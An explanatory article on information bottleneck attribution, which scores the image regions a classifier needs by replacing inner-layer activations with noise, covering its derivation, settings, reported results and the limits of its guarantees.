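# Information bottleneck attribution: finding the features a neural network needs by adding noise

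## Feature attribution and the idea of an information bottleneck

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region or a word, by its importance to one prediction of a trained model. Together the scores form an attribution map, which for images is usually a heatmap. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which replaces as much of a neural network's internal signal with noise as it can while preserving the prediction. A region's score is the amount of information, in bits, that still gets through from it.

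An example from the same paper shows why such scores are useful. A classifier that labels a photograph "locomotive" may have learned the shape of the engine, or it may have learned that photographs with rails usually have that label. Both kinds of classifier label ordinary photographs correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. But they give different answers for a locomotive in a museum hall or a stretch of empty track. An attribution map should show the difference beforehand, with high scores on the train if the classifier relies on the engine's shape and on the tracks if it relies on the rails.

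### Families of attribution methods

Gradient methods measure how fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. In a linear classifier, this rate is the pixel's weight. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended the idea to deep networks. Close to a given image, the network's score is roughly linear, so the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel can stand in for that pixel's weight. The paper's saliency map plots the size of this derivative and takes a single backward pass to compute.

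The derivative can mislead where the network's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u for positive u and zero otherwise. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the slope is zero and the gradient gives x no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, typically a black image) to the input x, and multiplies by the distance:

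a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

Here F is the network's output and a_i is the score of feature i. In the example, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. With several features, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Some methods also work backwards from the output but change the rules for computing the derivative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which discards the backward signal at a ReLU unit wherever the signal or the unit's input is negative. The resulting maps are sharper but no longer show a true gradient. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the output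 score as the total relevance and distributes it backwards through the layers to the pixels, keeping the total constant. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this kind of constraint and note that different distribution rules, which produce different maps, can satisfy it.

Activation maps start from an inner layer. In Grad-CAM, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. They weight each grid by the gradient of the class score, averaged over the grid's cells, then add the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. For VGG, a standard image classifier, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which they stretch over the image. The resulting map locates objects well but is coarse.

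Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the score drops. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple, interpretable model to the classifier's behaviour near one input.

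Learned masking, also a perturbation method, is the method most similar to IBA. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi use an optimiser to find the smallest mask that stops the network from recognising the object. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the mask can set pixels to a constant, replace them with Gaussian noise or blur them. An unconstrained search finds adversarial masks, which disrupt the classifier without removing anything meaningful, so Fong and Vedaldi build the mask at low resolution, penalise roughness and jitter the image during the search.

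One can instead search for a small region that is enough to keep the score high. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) covers both versions, which it calls "deletion" and "preservation", and fixes the area of the mask in advance. IBA is a preservation method. The two versions can select different pixels. If a photograph contains two locomotives, for example, keeping either one may preserve the label, but removing the label requires covering both.

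### Why the maps disagree

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog", with fine detail on both animals, whereas Grad-CAM marks only the animal named by the label. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation.

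Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from their assumptions rather than from error. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example that can be checked by hand. Let the model be min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders. It gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature is switched, and each feature comes second in half the orders. Both calculations are correct but use different definitions of a contribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey trace many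 disagreements to similar choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline, path and perturbations to use, and which quantity to conserve when propagating backwards through the network. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

Attribution maps are hard to check because the correct answer is usually unknown. If a map for the locomotive highlights the tracks, the network may really rely on tracks, or the map may be wrong. Comparing the map with human judgement does not show which, because an outline drawn around the train records what people find important. Deleting high-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the network's class score avoids relying on human judgement, but the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Fong and Vedaldi report an example in which a rival method highlighted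 a truck's back bumper, but perturbing a box over the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. This is evidence against the rival map, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from losing the bumper and how much from the odd-looking box. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of the altered data, faults of the model and faults of the attribution method.

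The scores also lack a common unit. A saliency score is a slope, an occlusion score is a drop in output, and an LRP score is a share of the output. IBA measures importance as information, using two quantities from information theory.

### Mutual information and KL divergence

Suppose a collection has 1,000 different photographs, each equally likely to be drawn. Half show locomotives. Tracks are visible in 450 of the 500 locomotive photographs and in 50 of the other 500. Y is the label (locomotive or not), and Z is a single bit indicating whether tracks are visible.

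Before anyone knows the label, the chance of tracks is 50%. Once the label turns out to be "locomotive", it is 90%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)],

and with logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. Here it comes to 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not a distance in the everyday sense: with p and q exchanged, the same numbers give 0.74 bits.

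Mutual information is how much knowing one random quantity tells about another. One way to compute it is to average the KL divergence just calculated over all values of the known quantity:

I(Y;Z) = average over y of D_KL( p(z|y) ‖ p(z) ).

The label "not a locomotive" lowers the chance of tracks from 50% to 10%, which by symmetry also gives 0.53 bits, so I(Y;Z) ≈ 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If tracks appeared in all locomotive pictures and no others, I(Y;Z) would be 1 bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no question with even odds. It would be zero if tracks were equally common in both groups.

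### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of the *relevant* part of a signal. Their example is speech. A transcript holds far less information than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it keeps all the words, so for someone who cares about the words most of the recording is dispensable. For someone who wants to identify the speaker, the transcript has thrown away the wrong part. Relevance depends on a second variable, and they proposed to compress the signal X into a summary Z that retains as much as possible about that variable, Y. In the form that the attribution literature uses:

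max I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

The first term measures how much information Z holds about Y. The second penalises the information Z keeps about X, with the weight β setting the strength of the penalty. Z depends on Y only through X, so it can never hold more information about Y than about X. Tishby and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimisation with β on the other term, and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) credits Alemi and colleagues with the switch. A large β means light compression in the original version but heavy compression in the one used here.

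In the photograph example, a larger β favors keeping less information. Keeping the whole picture takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits and fully determines the label, which is 1 bit of information. Keeping only the note about tracks takes 1 bit and provides 0.53 bits about the label. At β = 0.02, the whole picture scores 0.80 and the tracks score 0.51. At β = 0.2, the picture's score falls to about −1, while the tracks still score 0.33. At β = 0.6, both scores are negative, so it is best to send nothing.

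A fourth option, making Z the label itself, is better than all of these because Z then keeps only 1 bit about the input and provides 1 bit of prediction. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that whenever the input determines the label, as in most classification datasets, a copy of the label is an optimal Z for every β between 0 and 1. This copy is useless as an explanation because it doesn't show where in the picture the evidence was. An attribution method built on the objective must therefore restrict the form of Z.

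### A bound that a computer can evaluate

Both terms of the objective are hard to compute for real images. I(X;Z) requires p(z), the distribution of Z over all possible inputs, which nobody can write down for a deep network. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced each term with a bound. For the prediction term, they trained a decoder q(y|z) to predict the label from Z. This gives a lower bound on I(Y;Z) that rises as the decoder's predictions improve. For the compression term, they replaced the unknown p(z) with a simple distribution r(z), which was a standard Gaussian in their experiments.

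The substitution errs in a known direction. In the photograph example the true chance of tracks is 50%. Suppose someone puts it at 70% and computes the average divergence from that guess instead. The answer is 0.66 bits, above the correct 0.53. A wrong guess always overstates the information and never understates it, so the calculation yields an upper bound. Together the two bounds give a loss to minimise, averaged over the training data:

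−log q(y|z) + β D_KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

The left-hand part is cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss of a classifier. The right-hand part penalizes the information in Z. For that penalty to be finite, Z has to contain noise, because a continuous Z that depends on a continuous input without randomness can carry unlimited information.

Alemi and colleagues used this loss to train better classifiers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.13% of test images at β = 0.001, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. When β rose past about 0.01, the error rose sharply because Z then carried fewer than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

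### A bottleneck in a finished network

A network trained with a bottleneck adapts to it, so its weights differ from those it would otherwise have had, and it may rely on different features. Retraining an existing classifier with a bottleneck therefore can't establish whether the original classifier recognizes trains by the train itself or by the tracks.

Schulz and colleagues instead insert the bottleneck into a trained network without changing its weights. They choose an inner layer whose activations, R, still correspond to places in the image, and let Z be a mixture of those activations and noise. The optimiser adjusts only the share of noise at each position. The compression term becomes I(R;Z), the information that Z keeps about the activations, and the network's later layers serve as the decoder. Adding noise can only dilute what the network has already computed at each place, which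 makes it hard for Z to become a mere copy of the label.

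## How a noise mask in one layer produces scores in bits

Schulz and colleagues test IBA on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In VGG-16, they place the bottleneck after the eighth of 13 convolutional layers. At that point, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph has become a 28 × 28 grid with 512 channels, one for each visual pattern the layer responds to. That makes 401,408 activations (k in the paper), and the mask λ has a separate value for each.

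The layer has to come fairly early in the network, because noise in a cell must remove information about one place in the image. At this depth in VGG-16, a cell responds to a window of 60 × 60 pixels, so noise in the cells over the rails mostly removes what the network has computed about the rails. Deeper cells respond to much more of the image, and their coarser grid gives a blurrier map. In ResNet-50, the bottleneck goes at the end of the conv3 block, whose output has the same dimensions.

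### What the noise has to look like

The noise replaces an activation's usual values, so its mean and spread must come from data. The user first runs ordinary images through the network up to the chosen layer and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation. The documentation of *IBA.pytorch*, the software library released by Schulz and colleagues, recommends about 10,000 images. The user can reuse these estimates for every later explanation at that layer, until someone trains the network further.

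The bottleneck replaces each activation R with a mixture:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε ~ N(μ, σ²)

N(μ, σ²) is the normal (Gaussian) distribution with the recorded mean and variance. The activation passes through unchanged at λ = 1. At λ = 0 noise replaces it completely, so the value at that position no longer depends on the image.

The mixture needs to both damp the signal and add noise. Damping alone removes no information, because a later layer could undo it: if an activation is divided by 100, the later layer can multiply it by 100 again. Adding noise without damping does remove information, but it takes a lot of noise. If an activation has a Gaussian distribution across images, letting only 0.01 bits of it through would take noise with a standard deviation about 8.5 times that of the activation. The next layer would then receive numbers far larger than any it received in training. The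 mixture reaches 0.01 bits at λ ≈ 0.11, where the standard deviation of Z is about 90% of the activation's normal standard deviation.

The size of the activations matters because the later layers have fixed weights that were trained on activations within a certain range. If noise pushed the activations far outside that range, the class score could drop sharply even when the noise covered only an empty patch of sky. The optimiser would then have to keep the sky to preserve the prediction, and the sky would receive a high score for a reason unrelated to locomotives.

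Z only approximately matches normal activations. Schulz and colleagues show in an appendix that the mean and variance of Z can differ from those of R, because the mask depends on the image and so may correlate with the activations. Even with a fixed mask, the variance of Z is λ² + (1 − λ)² times that of R, or half at λ = 0.5.

IBA also draws the noise for each position independently, whereas neighbouring cells in real activations tend to rise and fall together. A later filter that averages nine neighbouring cells would cancel much of this noise, so its output would vary only a third as much as if all nine cells moved together. A heavily masked region therefore still differs from anything in the training data, even though each number in it has an ordinary size.

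Many units in a network output zero for almost every image, so their σ is close to zero and a slight response would count as hundreds of standard deviations. To limit this effect, *IBA.pytorch* sets a minimum of 0.01 for σ and treats a unit as active only if it is non-zero in more than 1% of the sampled images.

### An upper bound on the information

Written as an average of KL divergences, the compression term is

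I(R;Z) = E_R[ D_KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ) ]

where E_R stands for the average over the activations of all possible images. P(Z|R) is easy to write down. Once R is fixed, the only randomness left is the noise, so each entry of Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ.

Like Alemi and colleagues, Schulz and colleagues cannot compute P(Z), the distribution of Z when the image is unknown, so they also replace it with a simpler distribution, Q(Z). In Q, each entry of Z is an independent Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², which is the distribution Z would have if the mask were zero everywhere.

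Adding and subtracting log Q(Z) shows the effect of this replacement:

I(R;Z) = E[ log P(Z|R) − log P(Z) ]

= E[ log P(Z|R) − log Q(Z) ] − E[ log P(Z) − log Q(Z) ]

= E_R[ D_KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] − D_KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) )

The subtracted term is itself a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Leaving it out can only make the result larger. What remains is an upper bound, which the paper calls the information loss:

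L_I = E_R[ D_KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] ≥ I(R;Z)

In the paper's main text, P and Q are exchanged in the subtracted term, but the derivation in its appendix has the order given here.

The worse Q fits the distribution of Z, the more L_I overestimates the mutual information. For example, if one activation is Gaussian across images and λ is 0.5, signal and noise have equal strength and the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. L_I is 0.64 bits, because Z has only half the variance that Q assumes.

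Redundancy between activations widens the gap. Suppose two activations always have the same value and each receives its own noise at λ = 0.5. Together they provide 0.79 bits, since one largely repeats the other, but L_I adds a separate score for each and gives 1.28 bits. Such redundancy is common among the channels and neighbouring cells of a real network, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption will generally not hold. They are more confident in the Gaussian assumption, citing earlier work in which the outputs of linear and convolutional layers tended towards a Gaussian distribution. If either assumption fails, the bound becomes looser but remains valid.

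### The loss for one photograph

The prediction term is cross-entropy, as it was for Alemi and colleagues, and the complete loss is

L = L_CE + β L_I

For a single photograph, L_CE is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the class being explained when it receives Z instead of R. L_CE is 0.11 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%. The class does not have to be the one the network ranks highest. *IBA.pytorch* accepts any loss function, so a user can look for what supports "locomotive" and then run the optimisation again for another label.

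Mutual information is an average over images, so with only one photograph, the information term L_I becomes the sum of the divergences for that image's activations. This sum is the image's contribution to the bound on I(R;Z), which holds for the average over many images.

The two terms differ greatly in scale. If each of the 401,408 activations carries a tenth of a nat of information, L_I is about 40,000, while the cross-entropy is perhaps 1. In *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, a walk-through of the paper, Elflein explains that this is why β has k in the denominator. The paper's preferred setting is β = 10/k, or about 0.000025 for a layer of this size. The penalty is then 10 times the average information per activation. In this example it is 1, which is comparable with the cross-entropy. In *IBA.pytorch* the same setting appears as a β of 10, because the library multiplies β by the average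 instead of the sum.

### The score of one activation

The divergence for a single activation has a short formula. Let r be the activation's value for the image at hand, and measure it in standard deviations from its usual mean:

z = (r − μ)/σ

The lower-case z is a fixed number for a given image, unlike the random Z. On this scale Q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, while the mixture of signal and noise is a Gaussian with mean λz and variance (1 − λ)². For a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the divergence from the standard Gaussian is ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1). *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025), which concerns training with mislabelled data, uses the same expression for its compression term. Substituting the mean and variance of the mixture gives

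KL = ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1] − ln(1 − λ)

The result is in nats. At λ = 0 the terms cancel and the score is zero for any z. For an activation two standard deviations above its mean, with λ = 0.5, the bracket contributes ½(0.25 + 1 − 1) = 0.125 and the logarithm contributes 0.693, which total 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. At λ = 0.9 the two parts are 1.125 and 2.303, totalling 3.43 nats, or 4.94 bits. The table gives the score in bits for other combinations.

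| λ | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 6.63 | 8.75 |

An activation exactly at its mean still scores 0.46 bits at λ = 0.5, because an ordinary value is informative too. If a channel responds to long parallel lines, an average response rules out both a strong set of rails and a complete absence of lines. Unusual values score higher, and values equally far above and below the mean score the same, because z is squared in the formula. A cell can therefore score highly because some pattern in it is unusually weak, and the map looks the same as if the pattern were unusually strong.

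When the mask value λ is near zero, the formula gives roughly λ²(1 + z²/2), so halving λ removes about three quarters of the remaining information, and lowering it from there to exactly zero removes very little more. As λ approaches 1, the term −ln(1 − λ) grows without limit, so a perfect copy of an activation would carry infinitely many bits. This is also why Alemi and colleagues needed noise in their bottleneck.

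An activation's score depends on both the scale of the noise and the activation's distance from its mean. With a mask value of 0.5, an activation at its mean scores 0.46 bits, and one two standard deviations away scores 1.18 bits. Sarpong and Commey summarise the attribution as the scale of the noise at each location, which leaves out the distance from the mean.

### The Per-Sample Bottleneck

What remains is to find the mask. The Per-Sample Bottleneck fits a new one to each image, and Schulz and colleagues use the following procedure:

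1. Run the photograph through the network as far as the chosen layer and keep the activations R.
2. Give every activation a free parameter α, with a starting value of 5.
3. Compute the mask as λ = blur(sigmoid(α)). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−α)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the blur averages each value with those of the neighbouring cells, using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1.
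4. Make 10 copies of R, mix each with its own noise, pass them through the rest of the network and compute the loss.
5. Change every α in the direction that lowers the loss, using the optimiser Adam with a learning rate of 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 10 updates, then compute the KL score of every activation.

Computing one map takes 10 updates with 10 noisy copies each, or 100 noisy samples in total. Schulz and colleagues compare this amount of computation with that of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. It is far more computation than a plain saliency map requires, which is a single backward pass, and the optimisation must be repeated for each image.

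The starting value of 5 puts λ at about 0.993, so the network begins with almost undisturbed activations and still makes its normal prediction. The optimiser then removes the information that the prediction doesn't need. Starting from pure noise would probably work worse, because the network's output would be close to a guess and the gradient would provide little information about which activations to restore.

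A learning rate of 1 is very high for neural network training, where 0.001 is more usual, but the parameters have to move some distance in only 10 updates. Adam rescales its steps so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Ten steps can therefore take α from 5 to about −5, and λ from 0.993 to 0.007. At that λ, an ordinary activation (z = 1) scores about 0.0001 bits. So the activations that the optimiser discards completely don't score exactly zero, but they look like zero on any heatmap.

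Schulz and colleagues chose these settings by grid search, trying learning rates from 0.03 to 10 and 1 to 100 updates. They kept the combination that did best on a degradation test, which removes image tiles in order of their scores and measures the damage to the prediction. They therefore tuned IBA on one of the benchmarks they use to compare it with other methods, but ran most of those methods with the settings their inventors suggested.

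The blur corrects a side effect of how convolutional networks shrink their grids. Some layers move their filters two cells at a time, so a filter one cell wide reads only one cell in four. Noise in the skipped cells doesn't harm the prediction, so without the blur, the optimiser fills them with noise and keeps the others. The resulting mask is a regular grid of dots, which reflects the network's architecture more than the photograph. Schulz and colleagues show this pattern in an early layer of ResNet-50, where blurring the mask removes it.

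When the blur is part of the mask, each α affects several neighbouring cells, so its gradient is an average over those cells. The optimiser therefore has to adjust small neighbourhoods together and can't isolate single cells that happen to suit the next filter. Blurring the finished map would hide the dots without changing how the mask is optimised.

After optimisation, the network usually gives the chosen class a probability close to 1, often higher than for the original photograph. ResNet-50 ranks the right class first for 76% of test images without masks and 98.4% with masks fitted at β = 10/k. The increase occurs because the loss for each image already contains the right answer, so the classifier itself hasn't improved. If a car beside the locomotive had pulled the prediction towards "car", the optimiser would cover the car with noise and the network would predict "locomotive". Schulz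 and colleagues call this the removal of negative evidence.

The fitted mask also depends on the random noise drawn in each run, so repeated maps of the same photograph vary slightly. If the photograph shows two locomotives, the optimiser may keep only one, as can happen with a preservation method.

To draw the map, IBA adds up the scores of all 512 channels in each cell:

m(h, w) = Σ_c D_KL( P(Z_{c,h,w} | R_{c,h,w}) ‖ Q(Z_{c,h,w}) )

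Here h and w are the cell's row and column, and c is the channel. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the resulting 28 × 28 grid to the size of the photograph, filling in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages.

In the paper's opening example, a photograph of monkeys, the faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a nearby tree almost nothing. Each cell of the 28 × 28 grid covers 8 × 8 = 64 pixels, so 3 bits per pixel means about 192 bits in the cell, or 0.375 bits for each of its 512 channels. If the channels shared the total evenly and had ordinary values, the mask would be at about 0.4, so even the highest-scoring activations would be more noise than signal.

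### A factor of two in the reported information

One figure in the paper does not agree with the formula for the score. Before the first update every α is 5, so every λ is 0.9933. Averaged over many images, z² equals 1, because σ is defined that way, and the formula shortens to

λ² − λ − ln(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.9933 this comes to 5.0 nats per activation. Schulz and colleagues report 2.500 for the untrained bottleneck in ResNet-50. Converting units does not explain the difference, since 5.0 nats is 7.2 bits.

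Neither the paper nor the instructions published with Schulz and colleagues' *IBA paper code* explain the gap. A noise variance of 1 − λ in place of (1 − λ)² would produce exactly 2.500 and would also halve the average score at any other fixed mask value. A stray factor of one half anywhere in the calculation would do the same, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

If the cause is a constant factor, the ranking of regions within a map doesn't change. A different noise variance would change scores by different proportions. An activation with λ = 0.5 and z = 2 would score 0.86 bits instead of 1.18, and one with z = 0 would score 0.14 instead of 0.46. Anyone comparing absolute bit values between two implementations of IBA should first check that both use the same variance.

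At β = 10/k, the paper reports an average of 0.098 nats per activation after optimisation, or about 57,000 bits over all 401,408 activations. Naming one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that both classifiers were trained on takes only 10 bits. Part of the excess comes from the bound, which counts shared information repeatedly. The rest arises because IBA's mask can only turn individual activations up or down. To preserve the evidence for "locomotive", it has to let through many activations that also describe the engine's colour, texture and position. The bits in a map therefore measure how much of the layer's signal a region passes on, not its share of the 10 bits in the answer.

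### The Readout Bottleneck

Processing 100 samples for each map takes a lot of computation when there are many photographs to explain. For that case, Schulz and colleagues offer the Readout Bottleneck, in which a second, much smaller network predicts the mask directly from the classifier's activations. Schulz and colleagues took the idea from a 2014 model by Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge that predicts where people look in a picture.

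Training uses two forward passes per image. In the first, the classifier processes the image without noise, and the readout network collects its activations at five depths, from an early convolutional layer to the final layer that computes the class scores. These activation grids differ in size, so bilinear interpolation resizes them to match the bottleneck layer. The readout network then outputs a mask. In the second pass, the classifier processes the image with the bottleneck in place. The loss L_CE + β L_I measures the mask's quality, and training updates only the readout network's weights.

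The readout network has three convolutional layers with 1 × 1 filters, so it applies the same calculation to each cell without using the neighbouring cells. It gets wider context from its other inputs: the stretched grids from deeper layers, which add evidence from a wide area to every cell, and the class scores for the whole image. With the bottleneck layer alone, it would be severely limited. For a cell over the rails, the input thus includes both a local description of the rails and class scores that favour "locomotive".

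Schulz and colleagues place this bottleneck one stage earlier than in the Per-Sample form, at a layer with a 56 × 56 grid in both classifiers. They train the readout network on the full ImageNet training set, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 images. The paper lists 20 passes through the data in its text but 10 in its table of settings.

After training, each map takes one forward pass through the classifier and one through the readout network. Whether this saves computation depends on the number of maps. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so training for 10 passes over them, with two runs of the classifier per image, takes about 26 million runs. The same computation would produce about 256,000 Per-Sample maps, by a rough count that leaves out the backward passes for both methods.

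The readout network also has a harder task. A Per-Sample mask is optimized for one image, with that image's class in the loss, whereas the readout network must predict masks for new images without their labels. The classifier is therefore less accurate with readout masks. At β = 10/k, they lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 66%, while the Per-Sample masks raised it to 98.4%. Because the readout network doesn't take a class as input, it produces only one map per image and can't show the evidence for a second label.

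A predicted mask adds another model to the explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that an earlier mask predictor by Dabkowski and Gal gives attributions almost instantly, but somebody has to verify that the predictor itself is valid. The same applies to the readout network. If its map highlights the rails, the classifier may rely on them, or the readout network may have learned that rails are usually worth keeping in such photographs. The readout network is also suited only to the classifier it was trained with. Schulz and colleagues tested whether the maps would change when they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. They did not retrain the readout network for this test, and they warn that its results there mean little.

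"Restricting the Flow: Information Bottlenecks for Attribution" generally recommends the Per-Sample Bottleneck. It did better in the paper's benchmarks, and applying it to a new network requires only the mean and variance of the activations at one layer.

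## What a score guarantees and how the settings change it

Schulz and colleagues guarantee that regions IBA scores at zero are "not necessary" for the network's decision. Where λ is 0, the later layers receive noise unrelated to the photograph. If the network still predicts "locomotive", it can do so without information from those places.

For a score of zero to show that the network doesn't need a region, the prediction must also survive the noise. At β = 1000/k, the optimiser discards the whole layer, so every region scores zero, but the probability of the correct class drops to zero as well. Before relying on the zeros in a map, a user should therefore check that the class probability under the fitted mask is still high.

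The guarantee applies to the zero-scored regions as a group, and only while the other regions stay in place. If a picture contains two locomotives, one run may give a zero score to the right one and another run to the left one. Both maps are correct, because the network doesn't need either locomotive while the other remains, but it may well need one of them.

The guarantee also applies to activations, not pixels. In VGG-16, each cell of the map represents 8 × 8 pixels but responds to a 60 × 60 window, so a pixel on the rails lies in the windows of more than 50 cells. Even if the pixel's own cell scores zero, a high-scoring neighbour may still carry information about the rails. The noise fully cuts off a pixel only if it lies outside the window of every cell the mask keeps.

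Scores are never exactly zero in practice, and the paper's abstract extends the guarantee to scores "close to zero". An activation that the optimiser has discarded still scores about 0.0001 bits. A background of 300 cells contains 153,600 activations, totalling about 15 bits, more than the 10 needed to identify an ImageNet class. The usable amount is probably far smaller, because the sum counts shared information repeatedly and the later layers weren't trained to detect such a faint signal. Setting λ to exactly 0 in the background and running the network again would show whether its prediction for a given photograph depends on this remaining information.

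### What the unaltered network used

A region that the network can do without may still have influenced its prediction. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that information from a zero-scored area "might still be used when no noise is added". In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) use the term "hindsight bias" for overlooking this possibility. Someone who knows the outcome can find inputs to drop, but that information was not available to the network when it made the prediction.

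De Cao and colleagues use the example of a small network that reads a row of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. When there are more 8s, an exact search for the smallest sufficient input returns a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer as the full row. But the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must count all the 8s and 1s. IBA also gave low scores to some digits that the network had to count. De Cao and colleagues compared each method's scores for the network's hidden states with the correct ones, using a divergence that is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69 nats. The divergence was 0.18 for IBA, 0.27 for exact search and 0.00 for their own method, DiffMask.

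DiffMask predicts the mask from the network's hidden layers up to a chosen depth. It can drop a digit only if those layers already contain enough information to show that it is irrelevant. The Readout Bottleneck also predicts masks, but its input includes the final class scores, so it can use the network's output to decide what to mask.

### The bound and the single photograph

The nonzero values in a map have a weaker guarantee than the zeros. L_I is an upper bound on the mutual information only when averaged over many images, and one image's contribution can be lower than the correct figure. In the earlier example of photographs with tracks, the wrong guess of 70% raised the average, but it gives 0.17 bits for the label "locomotive", less than a third of the correct 0.53, and 1.15 bits for the other label.

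A cell's score in a single map can also be too high or too low when Q(Z) differs from the real distribution of Z. The guarantee for zeros doesn't depend on this approximation, because at λ = 0 noise replaces the activation whatever Q is.

### Why accuracy rises under the mask

Schulz and colleagues measured how often ResNet-50 ranks the correct class first with masks in place. They report information in nats per activation.

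| β | Per-Sample information | Per-Sample accuracy | Readout information | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bottleneck | – | 76.0% | – | 76.0% |
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% | 1.822 | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

Without masks, ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of the images. Per-Sample masks corrected at least 93% of those errors at β = 10/k and all of them at 1/k, even when the correct class had not been among the network's top five guesses. Schulz and colleagues think accuracy rose because the masks removed negative evidence, such as a car beside a locomotive.

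The objective favors removing evidence for other classes because this lowers the information penalty and raises the probability of the target class. The resulting map shows what is sufficient for the target class. If the network predicted "car" for the photograph, a map for "locomotive" explains a prediction the network didn't make. Even if the network predicted "locomotive" at 60%, with "car" at 35%, the map leaves out the evidence for "car".

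In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) study this problem for all methods that compute scores for a chosen class. Their example is a hospital discharge summary containing "denies chest pain". The full text may imply a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation for "readmission" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against that class, and someone who reads the summary without that word might put the chance at 80%.

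They instead recommend explanations that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their original values. De Cao and colleagues build a similar requirement into DiffMask, which limits how far the masked output may diverge from the original. IBA can be changed in the same way, because *IBA.pytorch* accepts any loss function. The user would replace the cross-entropy for one class with the divergence between the original and the masked output. Discarding the car would then increase the loss, because it would change the output.

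### Could the mask supply the answer?

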